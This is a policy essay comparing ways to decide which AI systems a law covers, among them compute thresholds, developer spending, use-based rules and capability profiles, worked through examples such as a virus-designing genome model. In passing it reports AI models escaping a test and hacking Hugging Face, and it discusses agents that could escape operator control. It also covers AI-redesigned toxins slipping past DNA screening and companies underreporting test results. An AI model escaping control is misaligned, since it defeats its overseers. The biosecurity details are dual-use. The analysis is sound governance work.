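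| The science model | Covers it, more strictly if customers can easily make it autonomous* | Misses it until somebody puts it to a listed use | Misses it, though the EU's threshold would not | Covers it |
| Cheap office agent, built by a start-up on a small downloadable model | Covers it, with more paperwork than the risk justifies* | Covers it if it screens job applicants, but not if it deletes email | Misses it | Misses it |
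| Narrow genome-design model from a non-profit laboratory | Requires a safety case only if the authority asks for one* | Misses the design, but may catch the order for DNA* | Misses it | Misses it |

The compute rule covers none of the five systems in the table and the developer rule clearly covers only one, but this is partly because of which systems the table includes. Both rules are meant for the most advanced general models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly leave narrow systems to other laws. A leading laboratory's strongest agent would probably be covered by both rules.

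Rules based on use work best for the two narrow autonomous systems, which regulators already have the tools to oversee. A profile rule would add little to a car permit that specifies roads, speeds and weather. It might make cars less safe if it allowed a national AI authority with no experience of traffic to delay a software update that fixed a safety defect.

Profile rules cover all five systems to some extent, but applying them so broadly would take a lot of work. If each of the 28,663 exposed OpenClaw installations that SecurityScorecard counted in February needed a safety case that took a week to review, one inspector would need about 600 years to review them all. The rules would therefore have to make whoever distributes the agent responsible for the safety case, with one for each product and its default settings.

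### The genome model

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained the models further on relatives of a small virus that infects *E. coli*, then had them write whole genomes of about 5,400 letters. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced viruses that could infect and kill the bacteria. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which could one day help doctors treat infections that antibiotics can't.

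These viruses do not infect people, and the developers had kept the training data free of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. But anyone can download both models. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues retrained a version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people and restored some of its ability to make predictions about them. This falls far short of designing a working virus, but it shows that excluding the data is not a permanent safeguard.

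By Aguirre's definitions, a model like this is strong only in intelligence, because it has a narrow subject and takes no actions. If it scores 0.9 for intelligence and 0.1 for each of the other two properties, the product formula gives it 0.009, the same as Knight Capital's order router. But the router could at worst bankrupt its owner and disrupt a market for a morning, while a model that helped someone design a dangerous human virus could contribute to a pandemic.

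The formula fails here, as it does for misuse generally, because a person supplies what the model lacks. Other software can supply it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could query the weaker model. Any general agent that can run software could use a genome model in the same way.

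Aguirre makes an exception for expert virology systems and notes that a US executive order treated biology separately. The order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences if their training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the biology threshold. Evo 1, one of the two models used to design the new viruses, took only about 10²², so it would have fallen below even the threshold written for biology.

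A law could instead list hazardous subjects, such as virology, and require a safety case for any system with expert ability in one of them. The number of properties a system is strong on would then matter much less for preventing misuse. The genome model, for example, needs supervision because of its expertise in a hazardous subject, and would need it whether it was strong on one property or all three.

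Counting properties would still be useful for risks that don't belong to any one subject. An agent that could escape its operators' control would be dangerous even if it knew no biology, and Aguirre's argument for multiplying the properties is most convincing for this kind of risk. A profile could also help to choose safeguards. A passive virology model mainly needs checks on who uses it and what they ask, while an agent that runs a virology laboratory also needs limits on its equipment and a way to stop it. A general model may also have abilities that nobody thought to list, so a broad profile is a reason to look for them.

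Neither method would catch a narrow model in a subject that nobody had listed. A list that is too broad could also do harm, since the knowledge that makes a virology model dangerous also makes it useful for vaccines. Laboratories without lawyers, including university groups that work on treatments for resistant infections, would be hurt most.

Rules on use offer a later chance to prevent harm, because a genome designed with AI can't infect anyone until someone makes it. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI can make this screening harder by proposing sequences that look unfamiliar but work in the same way. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft found that screening software missed many toxin genes that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned genes most likely to work.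 For this kind of hazard, requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders might do more good than any classification of the model, although it would not stop people who could make the DNA themselves.

### Computation as a stand-in for capability

A compute threshold is useful only while computation tracks what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why such thresholds worked for several years. Developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, which required scarce chips and energy that governments could monitor. Regulators could also use known trends to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

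Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the change to OpenAI's o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. OpenAI trained both to reason before answering, and o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to work on an answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Dozens of small models working in parallel would also stay below the threshold.

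The best recent evidence is in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations each. In March 2025, Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷, which was higher than any system had reached at the time. The cap would have allowed all of those Anthropic models, since each used less than a tenth of the limit.

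A lower cap would also ban models far less capable than the ones it targets. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. A cap low enough to stop a far more capable 2026 model trained with the same amount would also have banned Llama.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error. This makes the figure harder to dismiss, but the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, that threshold would still separate the top models from the rest, at least for now.

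Aguirre's way of counting might also give higher totals than Anthropic's. Under his rules, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations on the answers of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ would count as 3.5 × 10²⁶. This settles Ball and Ramakrishnan's question of whether to count the work of generating artificial training data. The rules help less with a harder question of theirs, which is whether every later model that uses a training method discovered by an AI system should include that system's computation in its total. Aguirre would stop counting where a human had made a significant change, so the answer would depend on how much the researchers had contributed.

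He called computation a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and expected the cap to prevent superintelligence, but not AGI unless the cap was very low. His main tools against AGI were capability profiles and liability. Anthropic's figures therefore weaken the case for his cap but strengthen his case for using other measures alongside it.

The forum post argues that lower computing requirements are also bad for any treaty that relies on finding large computing clusters. At about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 40,000 chips for three months, and 10²⁵ would occupy 4,000. Even the smaller run would be hard to hide under Aguirre's plan, which calls for closer checks on clusters of about 1,000 chips. A cluster that size would need about 13 months to complete 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for 10²⁶.

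That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models followed the same trend, reaching a given level of performance would take a tenth of the computation after two and a half years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models instead by how accurately they predict text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who thinks this is much better than measuring computation alone, because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Kaplan replied that the measure leaves out the later stage of training, which accounts for much of what makes models capable, and that companies could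 easily game it. Regulators also couldn't use it to assess Evo, which predicts DNA rather than text.

### How developers could avoid profile rules

Under rules based on capability profiles, a company can lower its costs either by building a safer system, which is the purpose of the rules, or by making an unchanged system look safer.

The science company could start by testing its model badly. Suppose the law counts a model as expert if it passes half of a set of difficult tasks, and the company tries five scaffolds that produce pass rates of 35, 42, 48, 55 and 61 per cent. It could report one of the three results below 50 per cent and call the model weak. It could also skip the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a serious flaw in any law triggered by dangerous properties, because the public currently relies on developers to discover and disclose what their models can do.

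An audit would help if the auditor chose the scaffolds and counted the model's best result. Aguirre's safe harbours already require the developer to show that a property is missing, so a company that had not tested its model could not claim a safe harbour. The regulator should probably assign the auditors, since a company that chose its own could look for a lenient one. Fines would also have to be large enough to deter companies from hiding a property. If hiding it saved $80 million and the company had a one in five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make disclosure cheaper. The AI Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3 per cent of turnover, would reach that amount only for a company with annual sales of more than $13 billion.

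The company could also split its product, selling the model as an oracle and, through a subsidiary, a program that carries out instructions in a laboratory. The first would have no autonomy and the second no intelligence. Courts and regulators have long experience with similar tricks. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several legal methods for treating related companies as one, including banking law's tests of common control, and they expect evasion by a handful of well-known AI developers to be obvious.

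Those methods work only if the same people control both parts. If an unrelated firm sold the laboratory program, neither company would be evading the rules, but a customer could still combine the two parts. The law would then have to put duties on whoever combines them.

A company could most easily avoid the top tier by leaving the scaffold to customers, because this requires no deception. It would publish an interface that lets other software send questions to its model, and customers would write the loop. A strict reading of Aguirre's definition of autonomy would prevent this, but only by putting nearly every capable model in the top tier. Companies would then gain nothing by leaving autonomy out, so the rules would no longer steer the design of the systems they were meant to influence.

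Duties on deployers, the businesses that put a system to work, could restore some of that effect. The model's developer would have to limit what outsiders could connect to it and watch for dangerous uses. A laboratory that added tools would take on the duties for autonomous systems, such as keeping logs and installing a stop control that the agent can't disable. This division makes sense because the developer knows the model and the laboratory knows its own equipment. The developer would also benefit from restricting access, since a model that customers could not easily put in a loop would still count as an oracle.

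This approach would not work for models that people can download. Nobody can monitor what users connect to their own copies, so the developer loses all control once it publishes the model. Aguirre would not exempt such models, and would have assessors assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. On that assumption, publishing the science model would be equivalent to publishing the agent.

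### Using several triggers

A law can apply only to systems that meet several conditions, or to any system that meets at least one. Suppose three triggers each miss 30 per cent of dangerous systems and needlessly cover 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and any one trigger is enough, the law misses fewer than 3 per cent of dangerous systems but covers 27 per cent of harmless ones. In practice, the triggers would miss many of the same systems. The table suggests that compute and developer thresholds often do, so using both would add less protection than if their errors were independent.

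It therefore seems better to use each trigger for what it does well. Spending or computation could determine which companies must report to a regulator, since both are known before training. Profiles could then determine what a safety case must cover. A list of hazardous subjects would bring the genome model under the rules, and existing regulators would remain responsible for cars and trading programs. Aguirre's plan has several of these elements, and the others could be added without changing it much.

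The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal centre define advanced models by the capabilities that matter for particular risks, and update the definition as models change. Such a definition would be more accurate than a fixed numerical threshold, but a company might not know in advance whether the law applied to it.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, already combines two triggers. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury.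 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A better trigger would not have helped if the law's duties left out this kind of event.

The cheap office agent is the hardest of the five to fit into a combined system. Its maker spends too little to set off a spending trigger, its model uses too little compute to reach a compute threshold, and it does not specialise in anything hazardous. A profile rule would cover it, but could do little once people had installed it at home. Requiring anyone who distributes such agents to set safe defaults would probably prevent more accidents than requiring a full safety case, and would cost much less.

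More capable versions would be a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also put resilience first, although they are much less worried about the models themselves.
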